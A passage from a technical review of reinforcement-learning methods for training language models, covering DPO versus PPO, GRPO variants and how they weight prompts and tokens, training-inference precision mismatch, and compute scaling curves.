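The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. Across 14 preference datasets, DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 for the SFT model. Even changing how one dataset was labelled made as much difference as switching algorithms. UltraFeedback gives each answer an overall score and separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness. When Ivison and colleagues chose the preferred answers by averaging the separate scores instead of using the overall score, DPO's average rose 0.7 points, from 60.3 to 61.0.

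Better reward models did little to improve the policies trained with PPO. One direct test of a reward model is to sample 16 answers from the SFT model and keep the one the reward model scores highest. By this test, a 13-billion-parameter reward model improved the SFT model's average by 5.8 points and a 70-billion-parameter one by 10.3. But in PPO training, the larger reward model raised the policy's overall score only from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly through a five-point gain on grade-school math. Training the smaller reward model on a broader mixture of data made it better at ranking answers but made the PPO policy slightly worse.

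The two studies' results on batch size appear to conflict. Xu and colleagues needed large batches, whereas Ivison and colleagues used batches of 64. When Ivison and colleagues generated 512 answers at a time, training was five times faster but the score fell by 0.6 points. However, they still updated the policy on 64 answers at a time, so the gradient was no less noisy and the later updates used answers from a slightly outdated policy. When they also sampled more answers per prompt and updated on 256 at a time, they recovered about half the lost score. The tasks also differ. A programming reward that is zero for most attempts gives a noisy gradient, so a large batch helps more there than with a reward model that scores every answer.

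### Fresh answers or a better loss

PPO and ordinary DPO differ in their loss, in whether they use a separate reward model, and in whether they train on new answers, so a contest between them can't show which difference produced the result. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), from Google DeepMind, isolates the last difference by comparing online training, which samples answers from the current policy, with offline training on a fixed dataset. According to Ivison and colleagues, the study used the IPO loss in both settings, so the loss can't explain the performance gap.

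Online training did clearly better than offline training. Of the explanations tested, neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data could convincingly account for the difference on its own. Policies trained offline were better at telling which of two answers people prefer, but those trained online wrote better answers. A low loss on preference pairs is therefore weak evidence that a model will write well.

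A separate reward model is also better than DPO at telling answers apart. Huang and colleagues trained both on the same summarisation pairs, in the same order and with the same learning rate. At all three model sizes and with all four seeds, DPO's implicit reward picked the preferred summary in held-out pairs less often than the reward model did. They suggest that DPO's task is harder because it must change the probabilities of many tokens to express a large difference in reward, while a reward model can do so through its last layer. The shared learning rate may have suited DPO less well, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, a more accurate reward is a second possible advantage for PPO, alongside its fresh answers.

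Xu and colleagues' iterated DPO has both of these advantages and keeps DPO's loss. On dialogue, it closed about 63% of the reward gap between ordinary DPO and PPO, so most of PPO's lead there came from something other than its clipped objective. On APPS, where test cases supplied nearly perfect labels, iterated DPO still finished below the SFT model at all three model sizes. It trained there on five programs per problem sampled from the starting model, plus solutions from the dataset when none of the five worked. PPO sampled from the improving policy throughout training, which may be why it gained more, although its extra tuning could also have contributed.

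## How GRPO and its variants weight prompts and tokens

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) trains on fresh answers, as PPO does, but has no value network. *DeepSeekMath* left that network out to save memory and computation. Training with GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. DeepSeek then used GRPO for its reasoning model R1. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) observed that many later projects adopted GRPO by default, often without giving a reason. Most of them train on tasks where a program can check the final answer, so the reward is 1 or 0.

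For each prompt, the policy samples a group of G answers. Answer i has the advantage

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation,

and all its tokens share that value. GRPO maximises

(1/G) Σ_i (1/|y_i|) Σ_t min(u_it · A_i, clip(u_it, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i),

where |y_i| is the length of answer i in tokens and u_it is the importance ratio of its token t. The minimum and the clipping come straight from PPO. The original version also subtracts a KL penalty, which many reasoning projects leave out. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, explain that a checking program, unlike a reward model, stays reliable however far the policy moves.

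With rewards of 1 and 0, the advantages depend only on how many answers in the group are correct. These are the values for a group of eight:

| Correct answers | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

The rarer outcome gets the larger advantage, and a group in which all answers are right or all are wrong contributes nothing.

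GRPO has a great many variants. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a handbook drawn from failed and repaired training runs, sorts them by which of five parts of GRPO they change:

| Part of GRPO | Examples of changes |
|---|---|
| Baseline and scale of the advantage | RLOO uses the average of the other answers; Dr. GRPO drops the standard deviation; MC-GRPO uses the median |
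| Importance ratio | GSPO uses one ratio per answer instead of one per token |
| Clipping | DAPO raises the upper limit |
| Averaging of the loss | DAPO averages over all tokens together; Dr. GRPO divides by a constant |
| Sampling | DAPO replaces groups that are all right or all wrong; S-GRPO rewards correct early stops |

Changing any of the first four parts alters only the coefficient of ∇log π, so it reweights prompts, answers or tokens.

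### How advantages weight prompts

In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) showed how the choice of advantage changes the objective when the reward r(y) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let p be the probability that the policy answers a given prompt correctly, which is the sum of π(y) over all correct answers y. Since ∇π = π∇log π, the gradient ∇p equals the average of r(y)∇log π(y) over answers sampled from the policy. That is the REINFORCE update, so REINFORCE maximises p.

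Other methods multiply ∇log π by a weight that also depends on the rest of the group. Suppose s of the other answers are correct, and the method gives an answer the weight b_s if it is correct and a_s if it is wrong. The probability of a wrong answer is 1 − p, so the answer's average contribution is

b_s ∇p + a_s ∇(1 − p) = (b_s − a_s) ∇p.

The number s varies from group to group, but its distribution depends only on p and the group size. Averaging over s therefore leaves ∇p multiplied by some function of p. Call that function h′, the derivative of a function h, and the chain rule gives

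average update = h′(p) ∇p = ∇h(p).

The method performs gradient ascent on the average of h(p) over many prompts, where p is the probability of success on a prompt. The function h increases with p as long as correct answers get more weight than wrong ones, and its derivative h′(p) is the prompt's weight.

Subtracting a baseline leaves h unchanged, apart from the constant factor by which Dr. GRPO's advantages differ from RLOO's. Rejection sampling changes h. Davis and Recht's version averages ∇log π over the correct answers in the group and skips the prompt if there are none, which gives a weight of (1 − (1 − p)^G)/p. As the group grows, this approaches 1/p, the derivative of log p. For GRPO with a large group, the standard deviation is close to √(p(1 − p)), so the weight is close to 1/√(p(1 − p)), the derivative of 2 arcsin √p.

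| Method | h(p) | Weight at p = 0.1 | Weight at p = 0.5 | Weight at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejection sampling, large groups | log p | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |
| Rejection sampling, groups of 8 | close to log p | 5.7 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| GRPO, large groups | 2 arcsin √p | 3.3 | 2 | 3.3 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | close to 2 arcsin √p | 2.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

Only the ratios within a row matter, because the learning rate can absorb a common factor. Rejection sampling favours hard prompts, and GRPO favours hard and easy prompts over those in between. Small groups weaken both effects. In groups of eight, GRPO gives a prompt with p = 0.1 only 1.25 times the weight of one with p = 0.5, compared with 1.67 times in large groups. Group size makes a bigger difference for very hard prompts. At p = 0.01, the large-group formula gives a weight of 10 and groups of eight give 2.6, because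 most such groups contain no correct answer.

If there is only one prompt, all these methods have the same optimum, because raising any increasing function of p means raising p. The same holds for many prompts if the model is flexible enough to answer all of them correctly every time. A model with limited capacity, or one that stops training early, has to trade prompts off against each other. Suppose it could make just one of these improvements:

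| Improvement in success probability | Gain in p | Gain in log p | Gain in 2 arcsin √p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard prompt, 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| Middling prompt, 0.50 to 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Easy prompt, 0.90 to 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.36 |

REINFORCE gains most from the prompt of medium difficulty, rejection sampling from the hard prompt, and GRPO from the easy prompt. If p is the probability of a correct answer, Davis and Recht see no general reason to maximize any transform h(p) rather than p itself. They compare this choice to choosing between logistic and hinge loss in classification, which is also how DPO and SLiC differ.

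In the derivation, only the difference b_s − a_s matters on average, so lowering the probability of wrong answers and raising the probability of correct ones move p in the same direction. Using both negative and positive examples can make the update less noisy, but it doesn't give the method a different kind of objective.

This result depends on two assumptions. The answers must come from the current policy, so the result is exact only for the first update on each batch. All correct answers in a group must also have the same weight. GRPO as published does not meet this condition, because it divides each answer's loss by the answer's length.

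### How averaging weights tokens

Take a group with one answer of 10 tokens and one of 100. The table shows what each token's advantage is multiplied by under four ways of averaging, with the constant in the last two set to 100:

| Averaging | Token in the short answer | Token in the long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Within each answer, then over answers (GRPO) | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Over all tokens in the batch (DAPO) | 0.009 | 0.009 |
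| Division by a constant (Dr. GRPO) | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| VL Norm | 0.009 | 0.0009 |

Liu and colleagues argue that GRPO's averaging introduces a length bias. If both answers are correct, the short one gets a larger update per token, so the policy learns to prefer brief correct answers. If both are wrong, each token of the long one gets only a tenth of the penalty, which makes wrong answers grow longer over training. Their variant, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), divides by a constant such as the maximum answer length. It also drops the division by the standard deviation, so prompts are weighted as they are in REINFORCE.

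DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of R1 trained without SFT, wrote longer and longer answers during training, and many people took this as a sign that it was learning to reflect. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on MATH questions with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. At first, answers grew longer under both methods as the reward rose. After the reward levelled off, they kept growing only under GRPO. Wrong answers on the test benchmarks were much shorter under Dr. GRPO, but accuracy was about the same.

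Open-source implementations of PPO had the same length bias. PPO's formula sums over tokens, but all five implementations that Liu and colleagues checked (trl, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero) divide by the length of the answer. Liu and colleagues suspect that programmers kept this habit from pretraining, where the division is harmless because every text has the same length. Comparisons of GRPO with PPO in these codebases were therefore between two methods with the same bias.

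Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, give the same account of the bias and add some evidence about its source. They repeatedly fine-tuned models on the models' own filtered answers. Models trained on both correct and wrong answers wrote longer outputs than models trained only on correct ones, as expected if lenient treatment of long wrong answers makes outputs longer. But the bias does not explain every effect of wrong answers. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on only correct answers with training on only wrong ones, and found the same performance trends with Dr. GRPO's normalisation as with GRPO's.

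Averaging within each answer spreads a long wrong answer's penalty thinly over many tokens, as the 0.005 in the table shows. Verma's handbook describes this bias but wrongly attributes it to averaging over the whole batch. It recommends averaging within each answer as the cure, which will bring the bias back.

Dividing by a constant also has a drawback. He, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *VL Norm*, point out that a long answer adds more random terms to the gradient than a short one. They sampled 128 answers to one question and found that the variance of an answer's gradient grew roughly in proportion to its length. If variance is proportional to length, weighting each answer by the inverse of its length gives the combined gradient the least variance. VL Norm does this, then rescales the weights to add up to a constant.

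He and colleagues call their method, VL Norm, unbiased, but they mean something different from Liu and colleagues. They assume that an answer's gradient is right on average whatever its length, and that greater length only makes it noisier. Liu and colleagues object that length changes how strongly a given advantage counts. VL Norm keeps this effect, weighting tokens within a group in the same ten-to-one proportion as GRPO, but it removes the gradual shrinking of GRPO's updates as answers get longer.

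He and colleagues compared the averaging rules using the same advantage formula, on mathematics and on CountDown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Over both tasks and two model sizes, VL Norm averaged 69.1%, GRPO's rule 68.0%, DAPO's 67.2% and Dr. GRPO's 66.2%. Most of the spread came from CountDown, where many answers exceeded the length limit. On mathematics, the three older rules were within a point of one another at both sizes. GRPO's rule narrowly beat VL Norm on CountDown with the 7-billion-parameter model, 82.7% to 82.1%. Each score comes from the checkpoint that did best on the test data, which inflates the results for every method. The results do not support the idea that Dr. GRPO's averaging improves accuracy.

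### Tests of the separate parts

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, tested several of these choices one at a time in a single codebase. They used the pretrained and aligned versions of Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and sets of 5,000 mathematics problems at three levels of difficulty.

Dividing by the standard deviation mattered mainly on easy problems. The policy soon got nearly all of them right, so the standard deviation became very small and dividing by it produced large, unstable updates. On hard problems, where rewards stayed mixed, training worked about equally well with and without the division. This fits Davis and Recht's formula, in which, for large groups, GRPO's weight on a prompt grows without limit as p approaches one.

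Subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch gave the best results on the pretrained models. All prompts in a batch then share one divisor, so this also weights them as REINFORCE does. Averaging the loss over all tokens worked better for the pretrained 8-billion-parameter model, while averaging it within each answer worked better for the aligned one.

Clipping also affected aligned and pretrained models differently. Raising the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28 helped the aligned models explore but did little for the pretrained ones, in which only about 0.3% of tokens reached the limit. With the limit at 0.2, clipping often affected words such as "therefore", "if" and "but", which can start a new line of reasoning. The 4-billion-parameter model did best with an upper limit of 0.32, the highest value tried, and the 8-billion-parameter model did best at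 0.28. The paper describes this as an apparent scaling law for small models, but a few settings on one model are weak evidence for such a law.

The researchers then created Lite PPO by combining the batch-wide standard deviation with averaging over all tokens. On the pretrained models it beat both GRPO and DAPO, although DAPO uses several more techniques. They present this as a case for simplicity, but it can also be read as a result about weighting. In each batch, Lite PPO weights every token by its answer's reward minus the group mean, times a factor common to the whole batch. Dr. GRPO does the same with a different common factor. Apart from clipping, the two updates therefore point in the same direction, and the optimiser's rescaling removes part of the difference in size. Lite PPO's success is thus indirect evidence for Dr. GRPO's weights on pretrained models.

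The strength of that evidence is uncertain. *Tricks or Traps?* reports most of its results as training curves, and its published configuration lists a single random seed. All the models belong to one family, and the paper warns that other families may behave differently.

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, ran a smaller set of tests with two seeds for most configurations. The model was OLMo 2 with 1 billion parameters, and the task was GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Four variants changed GRPO's weights:

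| Variant | Change from GRPO | h(p) in large groups |
|---|---|---|
| Constant length | Divides by a constant instead of the answer's length | 2 arcsin √p |
| Dr. GRPO | Also drops the standard deviation | p |
| Correct answers only | Also drops the baseline | p |
| MaxRL | Divides by the group's mean instead of its standard deviation | log p |

After 80 steps, the variants' average scores ranged from 49.7% to 53.7%. Two seeds of the same variant differed by 0.2 to 1.8 points. Dr. GRPO's two seeds scored 52.9% and 54.4%, and a single run of standard GRPO scored 52.6%.

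Two seeds are too few to tell whether the 4-point spread between variants is seed noise, as Hou concludes. The spread is more than twice the largest gap between seeds, so the variants may well differ. But two seeds give a poor estimate of how much runs normally vary. In Hou's longer run of standard GRPO, the two seeds finished 3.3 points apart when the model sampled its answers at random, so the ranking could easily change with more runs.

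The learning rate had a much larger effect in the same experiments. After 80 steps, the score was 52.6% at the baseline learning rate, 37.2% at a rate three times higher, and 45.4% at a rate about three times lower. Tuning the learning rate for only one of the variants could have made that variant win by a wide margin.

Whether the model started learning depended on the prompt. Without worked examples in the prompt, the untrained model answered 0.08% of the questions correctly. At that rate, 99.4% of groups of eight contain no correct answer and give no gradient, so a 200-step run with 6,400 groups would learn from only about 40 of them. With three worked examples, the model started at 18.3%, and about 80% of groups gave a gradient. Hou also trained on the bare question, where the model started at 0.23% and the two seeds reached 8.9% and 1.3%. None of the formulas for h can help when correct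 answers are this rare, because the estimate of ∇p from the samples is nearly always zero.

Liu and colleagues found a related effect in stronger models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five benchmarks when given the question alone and 0.0% when given the template from DeepSeek-R1. When they trained the 1.5-billion-parameter version on suitable questions, models that began with different templates ended at roughly 40%. Starting with a poor template can therefore make the gain from reinforcement learning look much bigger than it is.

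Clipping clearly helped once the data were stale. Hou split each batch of 256 answers into 32 small updates, so the last update used answers from a policy 31 updates old. With clipping, the two seeds scored 53.8% and 52.1%, about the same as training on fresh answers. Training without correcting for staleness gave 48.1% and 49.1%, and using importance ratios without clipping gave 48.0% and 46.3%. Xiong and colleagues also found that unclipped ratios were worse than no correction. Without clipping, a rare ratio far from one can dominate an update.

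### GRPO against training on correct answers alone

If these methods differ mainly in how they weight prompts, then rejection sampling, which trains only on correct answers, should come close to GRPO. Xiong and colleagues found that it does. They trained on problems from a pool of about 860,000 and tuned every method. One of the methods, RAFT, samples new answers in each round, keeps the correct ones and fine-tunes on them. RAFT++ adds importance ratios and clipping. These are average scores on three mathematics benchmarks:

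| Method | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE, rewards of 1 and −1 | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ finished within a point of GRPO on both models.

Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, obtained a very different result. The task was a procedural puzzle in which the model filters and transforms a range of integers and gives one number as the answer. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base on at most 100 prompts, using small added weight matrices instead of full fine-tuning, and ran three seeds per configuration. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning used 192 answers per prompt, all sampled once from the untrained model. Chaudhry searched over its learning rates and training lengths in 27 runs, but used a single recipe from earlier work for GRPO. The untrained model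 scored 67.3% on the 300 test problems.

| Training prompts | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | GRPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 65.9 | 74.3 | 8.4 |
| 100 of mixed difficulty | 69.6 | 78.8 | 9.2 |
| 73 that the model sometimes solved | 66.9 | 77.8 | 10.9 |

The tuning favoured the loser, so a neglected baseline can't explain the gap. In the first two rows, both methods also had the same number of sampled answers. GRPO's answers more often ran into the length limit and counted as wrong, which if anything understates its lead. Even if every cut-off answer from rejection sampling had been right, and every one from GRPO wrong, GRPO would have led by 6.0 to 7.8 points. (These runs averaged the loss over all tokens, and answers still grew longer, so averaging within each answer can't be the only cause of growing length.)

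Learning the expected format doesn't explain the gap either. A GRPO control run that rewarded any complete, properly stated answer scored 63.7%, and one with random rewards scored 47.7%. Both runs scored below the untrained model.

GRPO's advantage may also come from its built-in filter, which ignores prompts whose sampled answers are all correct or all wrong. Before training any models, Chaudhry predicted that giving rejection sampling the same filter would recover most of that advantage. The last row uses the 73 prompts from the mixed set that the untrained model answered correctly between one and seven times out of eight. The prediction failed, because training on these prompts instead of the full mixed set lowered rejection sampling's score by 2.7 points.

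Xiong and colleagues credited this filter with most of GRPO's gain over REINFORCE. Removing prompts whose answers were all wrong clearly improved REINFORCE's training reward, while dividing by the standard deviation added little. But subtracting the group's mean also gives zero weight to every group with identical rewards, and REINFORCE did not improve with that change, which fits their explanation poorly. Filtering may help when the algorithm would otherwise push down every answer in a failed group, as REINFORCE does with rewards of −1, but it does not fully explain what GRPO adds.

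Fresh samples explain at least part of Chaudhry's gap. Repeating rejection sampling for three rounds on the 73 prompts, each time with answers from the latest model, raised the score from 66.9% to 70.1%, which recovers 3.2 of the 10.9 points. This share is approximate, because the repeated version also trained for more steps and on more answers, and evaluating the same model on a different machine could shift scores by up to 2.3 points. Fresh samples could probably recover more, since GRPO sampled anew 300 times. RAFT++ sampled anew in every round and nearly matched GRPO. Hou's variant that trains only on correct answers also sampled anew in every round, and it finished within 4 points of the other variants.

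Davis and Recht's result supports the same conclusion. It assumes that answers come from the current policy, which is true of Chaudhry's single-round version only at the first update. After that, the single-round version keeps imitating answers the untrained model could already produce.

Prompt weighting could also matter. Chaudhry kept every correct answer, so prompts that the untrained model found easy supplied most of the training data. Hard prompts made up 34 of the 100 mixed prompts but only 595 of the 7,961 answers, or 7.5%. GRPO's gain was largest on hard problems. On the 100 hard test problems, the untrained model scored 29.0%, the single-round rejection-sampling models at most 29.7%, and GRPO trained on mixed prompts 58.0%. The advantage formula alone probably doesn't explain this gain, because in groups of eight GRPO gives hard prompts only slightly more weight than REINFORCE does.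 But a fixed dataset keeps the untrained model's proportions throughout training, while under GRPO more of the answers sampled for hard prompts are correct as the policy improves. This makes the effect of weighting hard to separate from the effect of sampling new answers during training, and Chaudhry did not test a version with equal numbers of answers per prompt.

The evidence on negative examples is indirect. In Xiong and colleagues' runs, RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about 100 rounds and then slowed down. Its entropy, which measures how varied the policy's answers are, had fallen much faster than GRPO's. Raising the upper clipping limit kept the answers more varied and improved RAFT++ later in training. Training on wrong answers may therefore help mainly by keeping the policy from settling too early on a few ways of solving a problem. The benefit was less than a point by the end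 of those runs, but it could be larger with only 100 prompts, which the policy sees repeatedly.

About 70% of the gap in Chaudhry's experiment has not been divided among these causes, a higher learning rate and, on the 73 prompts, more sampled answers for GRPO. Testing rejection sampling with new answers drawn at every step from the same 100 prompts would narrow the possibilities considerably. If it matched GRPO, stale samples would account for the difference. If not, the wrong answers would be the leading explanation.

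## Precision, stale samples and compute in large training runs

Even answers sampled from the latest weights are slightly off-policy in practice. Large training runs use two programs, an inference engine such as vLLM that generates answers quickly and a training engine such as FSDP that computes the gradients. Even with the same weights, the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. The gap widens if the inference engine has old weights, as it often does in systems that generate and train at the same time.

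### Two probabilities for one token

Computers round the numbers they store, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. The inference and training engines add in different orders, since the inference engine produces one token after another, while the training engine processes all the tokens of a finished answer in parallel. The number of answers in a batch can also change the order.

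*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares the probabilities that an inference engine and a training engine assign to the same sentence when both run the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The probabilities were close for most words of "The problem states that there exist real numbers". But where the inference engine produced "that", the training engine gave its highest probability to a colon and a line break. In a training run with a smaller model, the average difference between the engines was small, but the log probabilities of the most extreme tokens differed by nearly 1, which means their probabilities differed by a factor of almost 2.7.

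Numerical differences affect mixture-of-experts models more. These models send each token through a few of many subnetworks, and a tiny difference can change which subnetworks process the token, and so change the output of every later layer.

The denominator of the importance ratio should come from the program that sampled the token. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, split this ratio into two factors:

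(training engine, new weights / training engine, old weights) × (training engine, old weights / inference engine, old weights).

Suppose the inference engine sampled a token with probability 0.50, the training engine gives it 0.45 at the same weights, and an update raises this to 0.54. The true ratio of new to sampling probability is 0.54/0.50 = 1.08. It is the product of the change from the update, 0.54/0.45 = 1.2, and the mismatch between the engines, 0.45/0.50 = 0.9. Many implementations recompute the old probability in the training engine and use only the first factor. With a clipping range of 0.2, they would treat this token as being at the limit, although its probability is only 8% higher than when it was sampled.

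The second factor remains even if each batch gets a single update. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) write in *Nemotron-Cascade* that a single update makes the importance ratio exactly 1, but that is true only of the first factor. The errors also add up over long answers. If each token's log probability is off by a random 0.01, the total over 10,000 tokens is typically off by about 1.

### Collapse from rounding alone

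To test whether such small errors matter, the zero-mismatch study built VeXact, an inference engine whose probabilities match the training engine's bit for bit. The study then trained a mixture-of-experts Qwen3 model with REINFORCE, once with VeXact and once with vLLM. The vLLM run improved at first, but after step 280 its training reward fell from 0.57 to 0.26 and its score on the 2024 AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, fell from 0.29 to 0.07. The VeXact run kept improving, reaching a reward of 0.75 and an AIME score of 0.53. Only the inference engine differed between the runs, so the mismatch alone caused the vLLM run's decline.

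Using the sampler's own probabilities in the denominator only partly solved the problem. In GRPO runs with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the reward fell to about 0.4 with the sampler's probabilities and eventually to nearly zero with recomputed ones, while VeXact kept it at about 0.93. One likely reason is that the gradient is still computed from the training engine's version of the policy. In the first ten steps of a separate test, 17% of token probabilities moved against the sign of their advantage when vLLM generated the answers, and none did with VeXact.

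Some corrections worked much better. A GRPO run closely tracked the VeXact run when it capped the second factor for each token and discarded answers whose accumulated mismatch was too large.

Correcting by the exact factor is a poor option because a few extreme tokens dominate the average. Yu and colleagues measured the mismatch in a trained mixture-of-experts model and found that exact correction raised their bound on the gradient's error more than twentyfold. They instead cap the factor at 1 + λ(1 − p), where p is the training engine's probability for the token, so the cap is tighter for confident tokens. This gave the best average on five mathematics benchmarks for all three models they tried. For very confident tokens, however, the cap is narrower than the rounding error in the stored probabilities. Setting a minimum width raised the average score from 29.0% to 34.8%.

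### Does higher precision make the algorithms equal?

*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addressed the mismatch more directly, by reducing the rounding errors. Most training uses BF16, a 16-bit format that covers a very wide range but stores few digits. The next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.0078, compared with about 1.0010 in FP16, an older 16-bit format. FP16's narrower range can turn small gradients into zero, but standard software prevents this by scaling the loss up before computing gradients and scaling the gradients back down afterwards. Switching to FP16 made the mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller.

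Qi and colleagues tested this on 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved between 20% and 80% of the time. Since the model could already solve every problem occasionally, a sound algorithm should bring it close to 100%. In BF16, Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, peaked at 73% in one codebase and 84% in another, then collapsed. Capping each token's mismatch factor raised the peaks to 82% and 88% but did not prevent the collapse. Changing the codebase therefore affected the peak score at least as much as adding this correction, even after the researchers had fixed a bug in one codebase's implementation of Dr. GRPO.

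In BF16, the only correction of GRPO that stayed stable was one that discarded answers with large mismatch. It reached 95% on the training problems and 34% on the 2024 AIME. FP16 runs reached 99% and 39%, and a plain policy gradient with importance ratios did better in FP16 than every correction did in BF16. The differences between algorithms almost disappeared in FP16. The original GRPO scored slightly lower than the others on the 2024 AIME and slightly higher on the 2025 AIME.

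Fixing the mismatch narrowed the gaps between algorithms in this test, but the test made a tie more likely than usual. All the methods were approaching 100% on the training problems, which left little room for differences. Most of them also differed in how they handled the importance ratio, and that handling matters less once the ratio is close to one.

FP16 also helped with mixture-of-experts models, a 14-billion-parameter model and a model outside the Qwen family. *Beyond Precision* (2026) disputes that precision is the root of the problem. In its tests, changing the number format was not enough to prevent collapse, and it recommends adjusting the learning rate during training instead. Both results can be right if FP16 prevents collapse in some settings and only delays it in others, but FP16 can't be treated as a universal cure.

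### Stale samples need a different correction

In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) separately tracked the factor caused by rounding and the factor caused by old weights. The rounding factor stayed roughly the same size throughout training, while the factor from old weights grew as the policy changed.

They compared corrections on CountDown, the puzzle about reaching a target number, using a 0.6-billion-parameter model and 40 training steps. One sampler had current weights in a coarse 8-bit format. The other kept the initial weights for the whole run. These are the final accuracies:

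| Correction | 8-bit sampler | Stale sampler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| PPO clipping | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| Capped importance ratios | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Capped ratios and centering | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Training with a current 16-bit sampler reached 46.5%. Centering subtracts the average gradient under the sampler from each token's gradient, which removes a part of the update that exists only because the sampler's distribution differs from the trained model's. It fully made up for the coarse number format but did worse than capped ratios on stale samples. Which of these two corrections does better would therefore depend on how the sampler was set up.

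PPO failed here because it clipped relative to the training engine's policy just before each batch, so it never measured how far the policy had moved from the sampler's. Marek and Ryabinin had earlier trained successfully with PPO on stale samples, and Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of reference policy. That explanation also fits Hou's finding that clipping against the policy that produced the samples worked well on stale data.

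Importance ratios eventually fail too. As they spread out, a few samples dominate the update, and the effective sample size (the number of equally weighted samples that would carry as much information) falls. In a run with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the effective sample size dropped below half the actual number of samples at step 11, and the run drifted away from on-policy training from then on.

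### A ceiling and a speed

Most of these experiments are short. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours finding out which choices still matter in long runs. They mostly trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tracked its pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 answers to each. They fitted this curve to every run:

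R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

Here C is compute, R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain. The efficiency exponent B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

Two methods can change places on such curves even when they share a ceiling. Suppose both start at 0.2, have a ceiling of 0.6 and reach their midpoint at 2,000 hours:

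| GPU-hours | B = 1 | B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| 2,000 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 8,000 | 0.52 | 0.58 |

Someone who compared the methods only up to 1,000 hours would choose the one that performs worse at every point after 2,000 hours. Repeating the short runs with more random seeds would only increase their confidence in the wrong choice.

Different ceilings can reverse a ranking too. Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and fitted the curve to several versions of it:

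| ScaleRL run | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B | Ceiling A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (768 answers per batch) | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| 2,048 prompts per batch | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| Longer answers allowed (32,000 tokens) | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| Larger mixture-of-experts model (Llama 4 Scout) | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |

By these fits, the standard run has made 79% of its total gain after 5,000 hours and the large-batch run 21%, although the large-batch run ends higher. Three repeats of the standard run gave ceilings within about 0.02 of one another, so the differences in the table are probably real. Using the larger model raised the ceiling by 0.10, and no algorithm change in the study clearly raised it more.

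### Three losses and a 32-bit layer

Before settling on ScaleRL, Khatri and colleagues changed a GRPO-like baseline one part at a time, mostly in runs of about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. Of the gains they quantified, the largest came from using 32-bit precision in both the generation and training engines to compute the model's final layer, which produces the token probabilities. This raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

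They also compared three losses. DAPO's is GRPO's clipped loss with a higher upper limit and a different way of averaging over tokens. GSPO replaces the ratio for each token with one ratio for the whole answer, so it keeps or clips all the tokens in an answer together. CISPO caps the ratio and treats it as a constant weight on ∇log π:

min(u, cap) · A · ∇log π,

where u is the token's importance ratio and A, in this formula only, is its advantage. A token whose ratio passes the cap still contributes to the gradient, whereas DAPO drops it if the ratio has moved too far in the direction that its advantage favours. The table shows the resulting coefficients of ∇log π, with DAPO's ratios limited to between 0.8 and 1.26 and CISPO's cap set to 5.

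| Importance ratio | DAPO, advantage 1 | CISPO, advantage 1 | DAPO, advantage −1 | CISPO, advantage −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
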